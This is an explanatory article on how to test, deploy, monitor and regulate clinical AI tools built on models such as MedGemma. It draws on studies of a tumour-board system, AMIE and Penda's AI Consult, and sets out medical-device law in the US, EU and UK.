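The developer must first specify who will use the tool, for which patients, and for what decision. The Hull system has at least two possible uses. It could draft a record of the meeting, which a coordinator who was present can correct, or it could recommend treatment, where an omission might deprive a patient of chemotherapy. The 14 staff the team consulted were interested in both, but the team considers documentation and case preparation more credible for now. Each use needs its own tests because evidence for one does not transfer to another.

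#### Test on local records

The Hull team has done only a bench study, without patients. The specialists re-enacted discussions of six past cases in two recorded meetings. For each case, the model had to decide whether each of 66 possible interventions was needed, answering yes, no or not enough information.

MedGemma found 31.8% of the interventions that the specialists had chosen (about 14 of 44), and ChatGPT-5.2 found 13.6% (about 6). The paper's headline result, that MedGemma found 2.3 times as many, depends on counting "not enough information" as a no. If that answer counts as a yes, ChatGPT found 91% and MedGemma 83%. ChatGPT also found more when both models wrote their recommendations freely. MedGemma's overall accuracy was 83.6%, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 90%.

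Transcription is an even bigger problem. With the settings that worked best on the practice audio, the transcripts had 49 errors per 100 words in one meeting and 21 in the other, and preserved only 28% and 58% of the important clinical terms. Removing silences lowered the overall error rate but lost more of those terms, so a team that looked only at the error rate could have made the tool worse for doctors.

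A local test should use a few hundred of the hospital's own past cases, including messy ones, and compare the medical model with its general base model. Dhiman and colleagues did not test Gemma 3 27B, so their results cannot show whether MedGemma's medical training helped. Reviewers should also weight errors by their consequences, which the Hull team lists among its next steps.

#### Run it silently

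In a silent run, the tool processes live cases, but the people treating the patients do not see its output. This allows researchers to find problems that do not show up in old records, such as missing test results, without putting anyone at risk. The Boston study included a small test of this kind, in which AMIE's treatment plans were saved for the researchers and never shown to patients or clinicians.

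The rule used above for AMIE's chats also gives a minimum length for the run. To be reasonably sure that severe errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases, a hospital needs about 300 cases without one, which takes 15 weeks at 20 patients per weekly meeting. If a severe error occurs, the hospital needs an explanation and a longer run.

#### Deploy with review

The first live use should be small and easy to stop. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then paused recruitment until staff had reviewed all the data. Penda audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice, but clinicians had to request help from that version and used it in only about 60% of visits.

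Because the newer version runs automatically, dismissing one red alert in early testing could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, producing a string of irrelevant pop-ups. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history were also too frequent, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Staff who see too many alerts start ignoring them, which makes the review step ineffective. For the Hull system, a sensible review would have the specialists agree on treatment before they see the model's recommendation. The recommendation could still help them catch an omission, with less risk that a wrong suggestion would lead them astray.

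#### Monitor it afterwards

Performance can change after launch because the guidelines, the patients or the model change. Halfway through the Boston study, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but a hospital that makes such a switch should repeat its tests. Downloaded models such as MedGemma have the advantage that nobody else can change the hospital's copy.

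Small audits are slow to detect a decline in performance. Suppose 2% of outputs contained serious errors at launch, and staff check 100 outputs a month. They would expect two errors, and seven or more would be a clear warning. If the true rate doubled to 4%, each monthly audit would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding seven or more, so the problem could go unnoticed for most of a year. With 500 checks a month, the equivalent threshold is 20 errors, and the chance of reaching it at the 4% rate is about one in two.

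At Penda, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned from the tool. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, and only a review of the care they gave could distinguish the two explanations. For the Hull system, Dhiman and colleagues recommend monitoring whether transcripts preserve important clinical terms and whether the guidelines are up to date.

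### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A product sold to diagnose patients usually counts as one, but the model inside it is not automatically a medical device just because it can answer medical questions.

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

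- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A MedGemma tool that interprets chest X-rays fails the first condition, and a chatbot that diagnoses patients directly fails the third. A tool that suggests treatment to doctors and links each suggestion to a guideline might meet all four. The last condition is hard for language models to meet, because a fluent explanation may not be the real reason for the output. The Food and Drug Administration has revised its guidance on these conditions, so developers should use the current version.

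The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about decision support. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that recommends cancer treatment could easily fall into one of the higher classes.

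The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds further duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that requires independent assessment. The original text applied the duties to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check which date is in force.

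Dhiman and colleagues note that the UK regulates AI software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does this under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations derive from older EU rules and put much decision-support software in the lowest class, where makers can declare conformity themselves. The agency has long planned to move more of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

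### Who has to validate a tool built on MedGemma 2

*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents the model as something developers can use to build clinical tools. The model is not itself a medical device, and Google's published scores do not validate any tool built on it.

The responsibility passes to whoever gives the model a medical purpose. If a company turns MedGemma 2 into a product that calculates stroke risk from patients' records, it is normally the manufacturer. It has to show that the whole product works, including the database queries, the prompts and the screen the doctor sees. Copying Google's warning against direct clinical use onto the product would not help, because regulators also look at how a company describes and advertises its software.

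A hospital that buys the product still has to test it on its own patients and train its staff. A hospital that builds the tool itself also takes on most of the developer's work. The EU's regulation exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house from some requirements, but only if the hospital meets conditions such as documenting the device and reviewing experience from its use.

The first MedGemma models came under Google's Health AI Developer Foundations terms of use, according to Google's model card, and MedGemma 2 also has special terms. A developer has to comply with these terms as well as with device law. Accepting the licence gives permission to use the weights but does not replace a regulator's approval.
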